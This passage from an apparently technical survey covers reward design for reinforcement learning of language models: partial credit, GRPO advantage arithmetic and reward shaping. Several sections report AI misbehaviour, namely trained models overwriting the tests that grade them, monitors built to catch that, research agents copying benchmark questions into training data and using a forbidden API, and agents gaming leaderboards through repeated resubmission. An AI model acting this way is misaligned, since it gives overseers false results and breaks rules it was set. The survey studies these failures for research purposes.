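The developer fixed the problem and reported no change to the reward. The second run used a fifth of the learning rate, eight rollouts per prompt instead of four, three passes through the data instead of one, and a KL penalty. The score then rose from 0.345 to 0.995 on easy tasks and from 0.249 to 0.737 on hard ones. The same programs produced both the reward and these scores, so they are weak evidence of whether an executive would want the emails. The case also gives some support to partial credit, because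 the untrained model's replies to the same prompt scored between 0 and 0.65, and a reward for perfect replies alone would probably have given it nothing to learn from at first.

*CodeGrep* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared three rewards for a 14-billion-parameter model that searches a code repository and passes a list of relevant files to a separate coding agent. Each run took about 27 hours on eight B200 graphics cards, so these were not small runs. The first two rewards gave equal weight to finding the right files and finding the right line ranges within them, while the third dropped the line ranges.

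| Reward | Median file score | Issues the coding agent solved | Tokens per solved issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| no search model | | 25.8% | 631,000 |
| files and lines, with a discount for too many tool calls | 0.556 | 27.0% | 627,000 |
| files and lines, with the efficiency adjustment moved to the advantage | 0.556 | 26.6% | 584,000 |
| files only, otherwise as in the row above | 0.714 | 27.0% | 514,000 |

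The simplest reward gave the best search results and saved the coding agent the most work, though it did not help the agent solve more issues than the first version did. The coding agent could not use the line ranges, and many training examples had no correct ones, so the line-range score on those examples was zero whatever the model did. The model had not been exploiting that score to earn extra reward.

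Dropping this component also raised the training reward, from about 0.45–0.48 to 0.60–0.65. Here the run with the highest reward produced the best model, the reverse of Alshehri's result, because the dropped component had been lowering the average reward instead of raising it. The remaining file score still gave partial credit for finding some of the files. The comparison is therefore a good argument for not rewarding things that nobody will use, but it provides little evidence about whether to reward incomplete success.

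### Complete success can be faked too

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), published shortly before R1, claims that checking answers by rules is "resistant to manipulation or exploitation". This holds only if the model cannot interfere with the check. An open-source benchmark tested what happens when the model can interfere.

In one experiment, researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on 992 medium and hard LeetCode problems. A correct program earned 3 points and correct formatting earned another 0.5, so most of the reward depended on complete success. A loophole in the environment let a submitted program replace the tests that graded it. The prompt included the name of the testing function but not the fact that the model could change it. The researchers used a separate copy of the original tests to check which solutions were actually correct.

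The untrained model hacked or tried to hack in only 0.09% of its answers. With the loophole open, hacking became more common than honest solutions after about 80 to 100 of the 200 training steps in every run the researchers observed. In about 79% of cases on new problems, the trained models replaced the tests and would have failed otherwise. In another 14%, they replaced the tests even though their solution was correct. A run took about three hours on four H200 graphics cards.

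The researchers then tried to prevent the hacking without closing the loophole. Most methods used a monitor to flag suspicious rollouts. The training program then either subtracted 3 from the flagged rollout's reward or left the rollout out of the update (screening). One monitor used the original tests, so it was always right. The researchers also made less accurate versions of it by flipping some of its labels. Another monitor was a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's internal activations as input, and the last was Claude Haiku 4.5 acting as a judge. They did three runs of each combination.

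| Monitor | With a penalty | With screening |
|---|---|---|
| always right | about 0% hacking | 0.9% hacking |
| right 90% of the time | 15% hacking on average, one run taken over | more hacking than with the penalty |
| probe | 0% hacking | one run taken over |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | hacking mostly prevented, but the model learned less | two runs taken over, and the model learned less |

With the perfect monitor, the models solved more problems than models trained without the loophole, which the researchers could not fully explain. Models learned less with less accurate monitors, because those monitors also flagged honest solutions. The probe prevented hacking even though it was right only about 80% of the time during training, so accuracy alone did not determine how much hacking got past a monitor. Claude Haiku was right only about 50% of the time. It had trouble with long answers, and in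 one run that turned to hacking, the trained model's answers grew to more than 1,000 tokens.

They also tried inoculation prompting, in which the prompt encourages the hack during training and that instruction is removed for testing. The model is meant to associate the hack with the instruction and stop using it once the instruction is gone. Results varied widely between runs, and the prompt that best protected against hacking also harmed the model's programming ability the most.

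The failure with the 90% monitor has a simple explanation. A successful hack in the correct format earns 3.5, or 0.5 after the penalty. If the monitor catches nine in ten, the average reward for a hack is

$$0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 3.5 = 0.8$$

An honest but incorrect program earns only 0.5, so training still favours the hack. Removing the format reward would not help, because hacks would then average 0.3 and honest failures would earn zero. The penalty has to be larger than the reward. With a penalty of 4, a hack averages −0.1, but the model also loses more reward each time the monitor wrongly flags an honest solution.

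Defenders of outcome-only rewards can correctly reply that the fault lies in the environment, and that a model able to replace the tests would also get full reward if it were rewarded for each test passed. Rewarding only complete success leaves the experimenter with a single reward condition to secure, but the experimenter still has to secure it and define success carefully. In *ExecCritic* (2026), for example, one model learns to write tests that reject faulty programs. If a program fails to run because of an operational error, the training code discards the whole rollout, because the model would otherwise get credit for a rejection that its test did not cause.

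A more serious objection is that an outcome-only reward rewards honest attempts less often, which can favor hacking. In Prime Intellect's runs, the planted word took over soonest when the visible score required every rule to hold. Wu and Tang also found that hacking took over earlier when fewer correct solutions could influence the update. On a hard problem, an all-or-nothing reward with an insecure verifier makes honest reward rare and leaves a hack available.

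### Doing without partial credit

Even without a loophole, a model that never succeeds can't learn from an outcome-only reward, because every attempt in a group gets the same score. In *Agnostics* (2025), for example, a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model learning to write Fortran and OCaml earned no reward for the first several steps. Defenders answer that the experimenter should make complete success more common instead of rewarding partial success. The simplest way is to improve the prompt. *VTool-R1* used no format reward because clear instructions were enough, and in the study by Rank and colleagues, a few worked examples and plain formatting more than doubled the average score of untrained models. When a better prompt is not enough, there are three other options that take more work.

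The run in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* started with 1,000 repository tasks, which the untrained model solved slightly more often than the 700 terminal tasks that followed. The run also gave partial credit, so it does not show that putting easier tasks first is enough by itself. Ordering tasks this way requires knowing how often the model solves each one. Measuring that with 16 attempts on each of 992 problems takes about 15,900 rollouts, almost a third of the 51,200 used for training in the test-replacement benchmark. These extra rollouts would take up a noticeable part of a budget of a few hours.

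Easy problems may also be unavailable or of little use. Luo and colleagues found some public collections too easy for their model, while others contained wrong or missing tests. Wrong tests are especially harmful under an outcome-only reward because a single one can make complete success impossible. Luo and colleagues therefore kept only problems whose official solution passed every test, but this filter requires an official solution for each problem. Deng and colleagues found that if the verifier has a loophole, starting with the easiest problems can make the hack appear earlier.

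**Filtering uniform groups.** The training program can discard groups in which all rollouts succeed or all fail, and sample new ones until the batch is full. This gives every update a learning signal, but the discarded rollouts take as much compute to generate as the others. Agentica's *DeepCoder 14B Preview* explains that this added too much running time, so the DeepCoder team filtered part of the dataset by difficulty before training. Filtering beforehand saves time during the run, but it reflects what the model could do at the start. As the model improves, some of the remaining problems become too easy, and some of those removed as too hard may become solvable.

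Filtering avoids updates that would have taught the model nothing, but it cannot produce successes. Early in training or on very hard tasks, the program may sample many groups without finding a usable one. Larger groups are more likely to be usable, but they require more rollouts. For a future run that would reward only exactly correct answers, Alshehri proposes increasing the group size from 16 to 32 or 64, which would double or quadruple the number of rollouts for each question.

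Supervised training on successful examples before reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to succeed by itself. *ExecCritic* first trained its test-writing model on 5,000 examples from a stronger DeepSeek model. Alshehri's 450 examples came from the simple title-matching program and taught the model how to write its actions, though the model still scored well below that program. To get such examples, the experimenter needs either a stronger model that can already do the task or a program that can do some of it.

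DeepSeek skipped this stage for R1-Zero because it suspected that human ways of reasoning would limit what the model could discover. The resulting model often mixed languages and was hard to read, so DeepSeek collected thousands of examples to start training R1. A smaller model has more reason to accept the limitation, but it can also learn bad behavior from its teacher, as the cheating examples in Khalifa and colleagues' experiments showed.

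Supervised training also complicates the report, because the experimenter has to test the model again before reinforcement learning starts. Otherwise, if most of the improvement comes from imitation, it will credit the reward with gains that came from the examples. A more general problem is that all of these methods assume some existing source of success, such as easier versions of the task, a few lucky rollouts or a capable teacher. If a small model has none of these on a new task, an outcome-only run may use up its whole budget without a single useful update.

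## The case for partial credit

Under an outcome-only reward, a prompt teaches the model something only if some of its rollouts succeed and others fail. If the model solves a prompt with probability $p$ and the training program samples $G$ independent rollouts, the group is uniform with probability

$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

| Success rate | Uniform groups of 8 | Uniform groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 94% |
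| 2% | 85% | 27% |
| 10% | 43% | 0.1% |
| 40% | 1.7% | below 0.1% |
| 90% | 43% | 0.1% |

A run of 100 steps with 16 prompts per step and eight rollouts per prompt produces 1,600 groups. About 240 of them carry a learning signal at a success rate of 2%, but only about 13 do at 0.1%. Larger groups help a lot at 2%, but a group of 64 takes eight times as many rollouts, and at 0.1% all the rollouts in a group that size still nearly always get the same reward.

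The formula understates the share of uniform groups when prompts differ in difficulty, as real prompts always do. A model that always solves one prompt in fifty and never solves the others also has an average success rate of 2%, but all of its groups are uniform. For a given average success rate, the share of uniform groups is lowest when all prompts are equally hard.

*MODHARNESS-RL* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports the extreme case, from a set of text-based household games called ALFWorld. The model had up to 50 turns to complete a chore, and the reward was 1 for winning and 0 otherwise. A model that found the right object but carried it to the wrong place received the same reward as one that did nothing. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct won none of the training games before reinforcement learning, so every advantage was zero.

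The case shows that such a model needs another signal, which He and colleagues supplied through fine-tuning rather than partial credit. ALFWorld comes with a rule-based expert, so they fine-tuned the model for nine steps on 288 games that the expert had won, and then ran GRPO with the reward unchanged. The seven-billion-parameter version of the same model did not need this fine-tuning.

*SETA* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses partial credit. It is a collection of more than 4,500 Linux command-line tasks, such as configuring a web server or repairing a script. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the tasks, each with its own tests, from online questions and answers, data science notebooks and lists of commands. Rewards varied usefully between rollouts on 49% of the tasks when only a full pass earned a reward, and on 86% when the reward was the fraction of tests passed.

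Shen and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B on 560 of the tasks, after removing those that were too hard for it. Its average score on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a public test of command-line work, rose from 3.1% to 10.7% over eight evaluations. Their main results include no run with an all-or-nothing reward, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from partial credit. The rise from 49% to 86% measures variation in the reward, not whether the rollouts with higher rewards were closer to a full solution.

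### Formulas in use

The reward in SETA is the fraction of tests passed plus a bonus for finishing:

$$r = \frac{\text{tests passed}}{\text{all tests}} + 0.2 \cdot [\text{all tests passed}]$$

The square bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. With ten tests, a rollout that passes nine earns 0.9 and one that passes all ten earns 1.2, so the last test is worth three times as much as any other.

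A reward of this form also tolerates bad tests. One SETA task asked for a report with a count of successfully archived projects, but the tests demanded particular field names that the instructions never gave. GPT-5.4 tried the task five times and failed the same two tests each time. Under an outcome-only reward, nobody could have learned anything from this task. Under the fraction, a test that every rollout fails lowers all the rewards in proportion, and the division by the standard deviation cancels that change. GRPO learns from the remaining tests as if the bad ones did not exist, although no rollout can earn the bonus. (Shen and colleagues had a separate agent look for such flaws in tasks that no rollout had solved, and it discarded 94 of them.)

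A plain fraction treats all tests as equally important and unrelated. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *WEAVE*, built tasks in which that is plainly wrong. Each task combines several past changes to a software project, and some changes depend on others. Their reward has four parts:

$$R = 0.15\,F + 0.5\,C + 0.25\,S - 0.1\,B$$

Here $F$ is the fraction of new tests passed, $S$ is 1 if the task is completely solved, and $B$ is a penalty for breaking tests that passed before. The largest part, $C$, is what Li and colleagues call graph credit. It gives each change $v$ a credit $c_v$ that cannot exceed the credit of any change it depends on:

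$$c_v = \min\Bigl(\ell_v,\ \min_{u \to v} c_u\Bigr)$$

where $\ell_v$ is the fraction of that change's own tests that pass and $u \to v$ means that $v$ depends on $u$. $C$ is the average of $c_v$ over all changes.

Suppose a task needs a new file format, a reader for the format and a report that uses the reader, with the same number of tests for each. A model passes half the tests for the format and all the other tests. The plain fraction of tests passed is 0.83. Graph credit caps all three changes at 0.5, so $C$ is 0.5 and the total reward is about 0.38, compared with 0.9 for completing the task.

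Although the penalty had a weight of only 0.1, removing it raised the rate at which the trained model broke existing tests from 1.8% to 4.7%. The share of tasks the model solved barely changed.

WEAVE also compares rewards directly. Li and colleagues started several runs from the same four-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model, used the same tasks with eight rollouts per task, and tested the trained models on 300 new tasks and on SWE-bench Verified.

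| Reward | WEAVE tasks solved | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| no reinforcement learning | 9.0% | 57.8% |
| complete success only | 9.7% | 58.3% |
| fraction of tests passed | 10.7% | 59.0% |
| all four parts, tasks in random order | 11.7% | 60.2% |
| all four parts, simpler tasks first | 12.7% | 61.0% |

Both columns count only complete successes, so partial credit improved results on the same measure that an outcome-only reward uses. The uniform-group formula suggests why. At a success rate of 9%, an outcome-only reward gives every attempt the same score in at least 47% of groups of eight, and in more if the tasks differ in difficulty.

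The steps between rows are small, however. On the WEAVE tasks, the fraction beat the outcome-only reward by three tasks out of 300. Li and colleagues mention the simpler-first order only in connection with the full reward, so the random-order row is the fairer comparison, and it is six tasks ahead of the outcome-only run. Chance alone moves a score near 10% on 300 tasks by about 1.7 points, or five tasks, either way, and Li and colleagues report single runs unless they state otherwise. The rows rank the same way on both benchmarks, and a model with 35 billion parameters gained in the same order, which makes the result more believable.

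Imitation contributed more than any of the rewards. Before the runs in the table, Li and colleagues had fine-tuned the model on 2,304 successful attempts by a stronger model, which raised its score on the WEAVE tasks from 4.0% to 9.0%. The best reward added another 3.7 points. The two methods can be combined, but imitation is probably the better choice for someone with time for only one, if a capable teacher is available.

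Kang and colleagues put a more general template into the prompt for the agent that writes TRACE's practice environments. The agent first splits success into components, such as calling the right tool and telling the customer the right result. For three components $a$, $b$ and $c$, each between 0 and 1, the recommended reward is

$$r = \alpha\,abc + (1-\alpha)(w_a a + w_b b + w_c c)$$

The product reaches its full value only if all the components are present. The weighted sum keeps the reward from dropping to zero when one component is missing. The prompt doesn't specify $\alpha$ or the weights. With $\alpha = 0.7$ and equal weights of one third, a rollout with one component gets a reward of 0.1, one with two gets 0.2 and one with all three gets 1. This is much closer to an outcome-only reward than the plain fraction of components present, which would give 0.67 for two of the three.

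Under the prompt's rules, an all-or-nothing reward is acceptable only if the untrained model succeeds about 40 to 60% of the time. The agent should also aim for tasks that the model solves roughly 30 to 60% of the time, and for rewards that differ within more than 60% of the groups in its trial rollouts. These rules are stricter about all-or-nothing rewards than necessary. If all tasks are equally hard and each group has eight rollouts, a success rate of 11% is enough to meet the 60% target.

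### When trying the task costs reward

The previous section described models that collected a side payment and neglected the task. Simple arithmetic shows when that is the better strategy.

Suppose complete success earns 1 and some easier condition, such as a valid format, earns $w$ by itself. A model that never attempts the task can always meet the easier condition. A model that does attempt it still meets the condition with probability $a$ and succeeds with probability $q$. Not attempting earns $w$, and attempting earns $wa + (1-w)q$ on average. Attempting therefore pays only if

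$$(1-w)\,q > w\,(1-a)$$

The left side is what the model can gain from success, and the right side is the partial credit it risks losing. With $w = 0.2$ and $q = 0.1$, an attempt that keeps the partial credit half the time ($a = 0.5$) earns 0.18 on average, less than the 0.20 for not trying. An attempt that keeps it 70% of the time earns 0.22 on average.

An honest attempt can lose partial credit if the model reasons at length and reaches the token limit before it writes its closing tag. A model that guesses in one line never has this problem. Shen and colleagues had a similar problem with Qwen3-8B's thinking mode, which they switched off because it often exceeded the maximum length within the first few turns and spoiled a substantial share of the rollouts.

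Of the three quantities, $a$ is the most useful to change. If an attempt never puts the partial credit at risk, the right side is zero, and any chance of success makes attempting worthwhile. The experimenter should therefore reward steps that lie on the way to the solution, such as finding the right record before changing it, and avoid rewarding anything that a real attempt can disrupt.

The other protection is to make sure that a model cannot get partial credit without trying. Before accepting a task, Shen and colleagues run its tests on the untouched environment and require every test to fail. A model that does nothing therefore earns no reward, but one that does very little may still earn some. For one task, in which the model has to repair a Java program that writes a monthly report, they print five of the tests. An empty report file passes two of these, the tests for valid lines and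 for correct month numbers, because they check the file line by line and an empty file has no lines to fail on. Nothing indicates that the trained model exploited this, but an experimenter could find the flaw in seconds by running the tests on an empty file.

### Why a smaller weight may not help

Reducing $w$ seems to solve the problem. With $q = 0.1$ and $a = 0.5$, attempting earns more on average than not trying when $w$ is below one sixth. At $w = 0.05$, attempting earns an average of 0.12, compared with 0.05 for not trying.

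GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, so if one rollout earns 0.05 and the rest earn 0, it gets the same advantage as if it had earned 1. The weight on partial credit therefore makes no difference in a group without successes. The same is true of $\alpha$ in Kang and colleagues' template, as long as each component is either 0 or 1, because when every rollout lacks at least one component, the product is always zero and the whole signal comes from the floor.

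The effect is easiest to see when the model has almost stopped trying. Suppose seven rollouts in a group collect $w$ and one attempts the task. There are three possible results:

- The attempt succeeds, with probability $q$, and its advantage is +2.65.
- It fails but keeps the partial credit, and all advantages are zero.
- It fails and loses the partial credit, with probability $1-a$, and its advantage is −2.65.

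On average, training encourages the attempt only if $q > 1-a$, regardless of the weight $w$. With $q = 0.1$, an attempt would have to keep the partial credit more than 90% of the time, however small that credit is.

The next table shows similar behavior in more balanced groups, where four rollouts skip the task and four attempt it, again with $q = 0.1$ and $a = 0.5$. The last column averages over all possible results of the four attempts.

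| Weight $w$ | Reward for skipping | Average reward for attempting | Average advantage of an attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.18 | −0.32 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.12 | −0.28 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.10 | −0.27 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.10 | +0.14 |

At a weight of 0.01, attempting earns ten times as much as skipping, yet training still pushes the model towards skipping. In 66% of these groups no attempt succeeds, and the attempts that lost the 0.01 partial credit stand out as the lowest-scoring rollouts. The push reverses only when the partial credit is removed entirely, so an experimenter that gradually lowers the weight during a run should lower it to zero.

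The same arithmetic explains why partial credit works so well at the start of a hard task. If no rollout succeeds, even a tiny reward for progress produces a full-sized update, so giving it a larger weight would gain nothing. Kang and colleagues present this insensitivity to scale as an advantage because it lets environments with different reward ranges train equally strongly. Whether it helps or harms depends on which behavior earns the partial credit.

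Some variants of GRPO, such as Dr. GRPO, don't divide by the group's standard deviation, so the advantage is the reward minus the group's mean. In a group of eight, a lone reward of 0.05 gets an advantage of +0.044 and a lone reward of 1 gets +0.875, the same 20-to-1 ratio as the rewards. In the table's second row, the average advantage of an attempt becomes +0.035, and the farming condition is reliable again.

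Dropping the division does not fully solve the problem, because Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, scales its steps by the recent size of the gradients. If nearly every group in a run contains only partial credit, the gradients are small and Adam enlarges the steps. Small weights therefore work as intended only when the batches also contain some complete successes.

### Partial credit with a guarantee

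In *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations* (1999), Ng, Harada and Russell proved that one kind of partial credit never changes which behaviour is best. The method is potential-based shaping. The experimenter chooses a potential $\Phi(s)$, a number for how promising a situation $s$ is, such as the fraction of tests that the code passes at that moment. A step from situation $s_t$ to $s_{t+1}$ then earns a bonus of

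$$\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less if it is below 1. Without discounting, the model earns something for each step forward and pays the same amount back for each step backward. Going in circles earns nothing, so the models in the Boat Race game could not have collected such a bonus by stepping on and off the same tile.

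GRPO usually adds up the rewards of a rollout without discounting, so $\gamma = 1$. Over a rollout of $T$ steps, all the intermediate potentials cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \bigl(\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\bigr) = \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

For tasks that end, the guarantee requires the potential to be zero at the end, so shaping adds only $-\Phi(s_0)$ to a rollout's return. All rollouts on one prompt start in the same state, so they all receive the same constant, and GRPO removes it when it subtracts the group's mean. The advantages are the same as they would be without shaping, and the rollouts in a group where every one fails still have identical rewards.

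Suppose one rollout passes three of ten tests after its first edit and seven after its second, then stops. It earns bonuses of 0.3 and 0.4 and loses 0.7 at the end, for a total of zero. A rollout that does nothing also gets zero, although the first rollout came much closer to a solution.

Leaving out the final deduction because it appears to punish progress removes the guarantee. The first rollout then keeps its 0.7, the fraction of tests passed, which is SETA's reward without the bonus. A subtler error is to copy the formula with a textbook discount factor such as 0.99 when the program still adds up the rewards without discounting. The potentials then no longer cancel, and each step the model spends in a promising situation lowers its total reward by one hundredth of that situation's potential. As a result, the model gets slightly more reward by making its progress late.

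The bonuses carry information only if the algorithm assigns credit to individual steps and gives more weight to the change right after a step than to what happens later, as PPO usually does using its second network. If a step gets full credit for all the rewards that follow it, the later bonuses cancel as before, leaving $-\Phi(s_t)$, which depends on the state before the step and not on what the model did. With more weight on the immediate change, an edit that takes the code from three passing tests to seven can earn credit even in a rollout that fails.

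That brings back the extra memory and tuning that GRPO was designed to avoid. The theorem also covers only the best possible behaviour, which a run of 100 steps rarely reaches. In plain GRPO with one score per rollout, potential-based shaping adds no learning signal. Ordinary partial credit does add one, but without the theorem's guarantee.

### Which reward suits which task

In many cases, the starting model's success rate determines whether partial credit is needed. With eight rollouts per prompt and equally hard prompts, about half of the groups contain both successes and failures once the success rate reaches 8%. At or above that rate, an outcome-only reward usually provides enough signal, and each additional reward gives the model one more thing to exploit. Below about 1%, more than nine in ten groups have the same outcome on every rollout, and the experimenter has to change something.

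Partial credit is a good choice at that point if the model can earn it only by making progress and does not risk losing it by going further. Tests can qualify when they check separate pieces of real work, especially if the reward follows the order in which the pieces depend on each other, as in WEAVE. Format tags, counts of tool calls and tests that an empty file passes do not qualify.

The argument for outcome-only rewards is stronger when there is an easy way to raise the success rate. ALFWorld had an expert to provide examples, and an AI agent running an experiment is often far more capable than the model it trains, so it can write worked examples itself. It can also choose a larger model to train. He et al. chose a model family for each environment partly because models from other families barely learned or had little left to learn.

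Partial scores can help in choosing training tasks, even when the reward counts only full success. When Qwen3-8B passed some tests of a SETA task but never all of them, an agent wrote an easier version. Across 505 pairs of original and rewritten tasks, the median share of tests passed rose from 6% to 38%, and 77% of the rewritten tasks were in fact easier for the model. Shen and colleagues also used partial credit in the reward, but the method would supply tasks of suitable difficulty to an outcome-only run too.

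There is little dispute about partial credit for some tasks, because an incomplete result is useful in itself. He and colleagues also trained models to find the files, modules and functions that a software fix should change, and rewarded them with the sum of three F1 scores. A developer who is given two of the three files that need changing is better off than one who is given none, so the partial score is part of the intended task rather than a stand-in for it. This reasoning does not apply to a program that passes nine tests out of ten but fails the one that checks whether it charges the right customer.

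When it is unclear whether partial credit would help, an experimenter can get some evidence before training. It can sample eight rollouts on each of a few dozen prompts, score them with and without partial credit, and count the groups in which all eight scores are the same under each reward. If partial credit adds few groups with differing scores, there is little reason to accept its risks. If it adds many, the experimenter should read some of the rollouts that only partial credit separates and check whether the higher-scoring ones are closer to a solution.

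A training comparison would then settle the matter for that task. Li and colleagues' design is a good model, with the same starting weights, tasks and number of rollouts for each reward. It needs four additions:

- The order of the tasks should be the same in every run.
- Each reward needs at least three runs with different seeds.
- One set of runs should combine an outcome-only reward with a short stage of imitation, since that is the strongest alternative to partial credit.
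- Each reward needs runs with and without the division by the standard deviation, because a partial reward that fails with the division may work without it.

Every run should count the rollouts it discards as well as those it trains on, and the experimenter should judge all of them by complete success on held-out problems. The number of problems depends on the size of the difference. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 10% to 30%, one needs about 60 problems per reward, which a small run can afford. An improvement from 10% to 13%, the size of the largest gap between rewards in WEAVE's comparison, takes nearly 1,800. (Both figures ignore the variation between seeds.)

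The runs should also be as long as the run the experimenter plans to report. The study of pass-rate rewards found that partial credit tends to speed up early learning, so a comparison that stops after 30 steps may favour it even if the outcome-only run would have caught up by step 200. A 30-step comparison is appropriate if the planned run is also 30 steps.

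## Whether an agent can be trusted to judge its own runs

A comparison between two rewards can't show which is better if the agent running it misreports the result. The agent might game the metric, or honestly fail to notice that the trained model has hacked the reward. There are three main proposals to guard against this. The most permissive lets the agent audit itself, provided its instructions explain what counts as cheating and what to check. Another has a separate model read the agent's code and logs. The strictest requires people to set the measure of success beforehand and read the evidence themselves.

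### What agents did with a score at stake

PostTrainBench provides a detailed record of how agents run experiments under pressure. It gave them ten hours on one H100 to train a small model, and paired four base models with seven benchmarks. The rules forbade agents to train on test questions, change the evaluation code or submit a different model. A language model checked the scripts and data from each run for cheating, and any run it caught received the untrained model's score.

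Rank and colleagues report 23 flags for contaminated training data across five agents. Claude Opus 4.6, which had the highest average score, received 12 of them in 84 runs. Eight of those 12 flags were on HumanEval, a test of short Python functions. Opus 4.6 attempted HumanEval 12 times, three times with each of the four base models, so if no run received two flags, the judge flagged two thirds of those attempts.

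The contamination took several forms:

- The agent running MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 questions of a science test and repeated them ten times. A comment in its code gave the purpose as overfitting to the test.
- Opus 4.6 copied test questions into a script that prepared its training data. In one case it added "_custom" to the function names and left the logic and test cases unchanged.
- Opus 4.6 also looked up which questions its model had failed on BFCL, a test of function calling, and wrote training examples aimed at those failures.
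- In another run, it loaded a public dataset that contains problems derived from HumanEval.

The renamed functions are hard to explain as an accident, but using the public dataset could easily have been one. GPT-5.1 Codex Max may also have made a mistake when it trained three of the four base models on BFCL's test questions. The public copy of BFCL labels those questions "train", and Rank and colleagues say the agent often failed to recognize them as test questions, though they still count this as reward hacking. But an agent misled by a label has made a mistake and should not be grouped with one that disguises copied questions.

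GPT-5.1 Codex Max also broke a rule it had clearly understood. It was training a four-billion-parameter model for creative writing, and the evaluation script prohibited using the OpenAI API for anything except evaluation. After about two and a half hours, the agent noted that it could not generate training data with the API and switched to public datasets. Several training runs then produced garbled text. Around the seventh hour, it considered using the API to generate 200 to 500 examples, then did so without mentioning the rule again. Rank and colleagues think the rule had probably dropped out of the agent's context window, the limited amount of text it can consider at once. That is plausible for such a long session, but the log would look much the same if the agent had remembered the rule and ignored it.

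Rank and colleagues see a link between capability and rule-breaking, since the best agent, Opus 4.6, was also the worst offender. The link is weak, because Gemini 3.1 Pro came a close second, with 21.6% against 23.2%, and had no flags. In a later version of the paper, for ICML 2026, the best agent scores 27.9%, while the official versions of the models still score 51.1%. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the benchmark's maintainers audited the leaderboard again after agents had built training data around test items, drawn on outside models and submitted ready-made models.

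Almost all of this is metric gaming, and little of it involved reinforcement learning. Only agents based on Claude used GRPO, with Sonnet 4.6 using it in 33% of its tasks and Opus 4.6 in 3%. They always fine-tuned the model on examples first, and their rewards checked whether the extracted answer matched the correct one. The judge checked for contaminated data and forbidden models, so we can't tell from its flags whether any of the trained models exploited those rewards.

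### Letting the experimenter audit itself

The agent that launched a run knows more about it than anyone else. It wrote the reward, it can open every rollout, and it knows which shortcuts it considered. If it follows instructions, telling it what to avoid and what to look for takes almost no effort.

Some evidence suggests that such instructions work. In records that Li, Jin and colleagues collected of agents doing machine learning research, the agents rarely cheated when their instructions explicitly prohibited it. In an early version of PostTrainBench with simpler prompts, a Codex agent edited the evaluation code to raise its score, and Claude submitted a model that someone else had already tuned. Rank and colleagues then made the prompts more explicit and added the judge. They also found that the rule about the OpenAI API made forbidden data generation much less common. In one later run,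 Claude noticed that the official tuned version of the model it was training was good at function calling, but reread its instructions and decided not to use it.

Agents can also be surprisingly frank about what they are doing. One research group ran fleets of four to six Claude agents on three alignment tasks, usually for about 16 hours. The agents submitted their findings to a shared leaderboard, which scored each submission on a held-out metric and let the agents read each other's work. During runs, the researchers copied an agent's conversation and asked the copy what it was working on. A judge model then rated how closely the agent's goal and behaviour matched what the researchers wanted.

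In one run, the agents had to teach a model some made-up concepts without making it incoherent. The score rose steadily, and the researcher in charge thought the run had gone well. Check-ins with the agents showed that one had stopped its own experiment to copy a competitor's and that another was trying directly to raise the held-out score. A third had decided that this score was mostly noise and made more than ten nearly identical submissions in a row. The agents explained this openly when asked. Because an agent could lie in a check-in, an answer that reports no problems is weaker evidence than an admission.

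The best evidence that agents can audit their own runs comes from one in which the official metric failed. The agents had to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour set off by a particular trigger, that would survive further training. They reached the maximum score almost at once. They then built harder tests of their own, used these to improve their methods, and found a way to make the backdoor survive random fine-tuning. When the researchers repeated the run with one fewer agent, much the same happened. The researchers considered this by far the most successful of their three tasks, and suspect it went well because the agents no longer had a score to maximise.

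The remaining task went badly. The agents had to gather evidence for a claim about Claude's influence on AI safety researchers and write a blog post, which a language model judged. They soon worked out that the judge gave different scores to the same text. After about 150 submissions, the post had barely changed, and all the agents were resubmitting identical work, hoping for a lucky score. Resubmitting raises the final score if only the best score counts. If the judge's scores for one text have a standard deviation of five points, the best of 50 identical submissions will score about 11 points above the text's true average.

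The researchers stepped in and asked for real research, but the agents kept following their original instruction to maximize the score. A second run, which used Claude Opus 4.8 instead of Claude Fable 5, ended the same way. One agent that restarted with an empty context began collecting new data from a web forum, but it went back to maximizing the score when it lost first place on the leaderboard.

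Telling an agent what the true goal is may not be enough either. One developer had Claude write a program that turns images into polygons, and told it that only a hidden test set mattered and that the visible validation score was a proxy. The last 13 of its 20 submissions were the same algorithm with different random seeds. (The developer had also told Claude to submit 20 times, so it may partly have been filling a quota.)

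A general instruction to be honest can compete with a specific instruction to raise a number, and in long sessions agents often follow the second. Someone who wants an agent to audit its own runs should therefore avoid giving it a target. An agent told to "find out whether this reward improves arithmetic, and report the result either way" has much less to gain from a flattering answer than one told to "get accuracy above 60%". The backdoor runs suggest that avoiding a target could help a lot, but three tasks are too few to say how much.

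### Using a second agent as auditor

A separate auditor starts with the rules at the top of its context, without the experimenter's seven hours of failed attempts to improve a model. It also gains nothing if the experimenter's score goes up. The auditor can be a fresh session of the same model that ran the experiment, which makes it nearly as easy to set up as self-audit.

Li, Jin and colleagues had Muse Spark 1.1, a model from Meta, build benchmarks for research agents, and had other sessions of the same model review each version. These sessions found one benchmark whose supporting files gave away the answers, and another that cited a book chapter although the saved file was only a copy of a website's home page. The scores could not have revealed either problem, since a leaked answer key raises scores just as an easy test does. A fresh session can therefore find faults that an earlier session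 of the same model left in place, though these examples do not show how many it misses.

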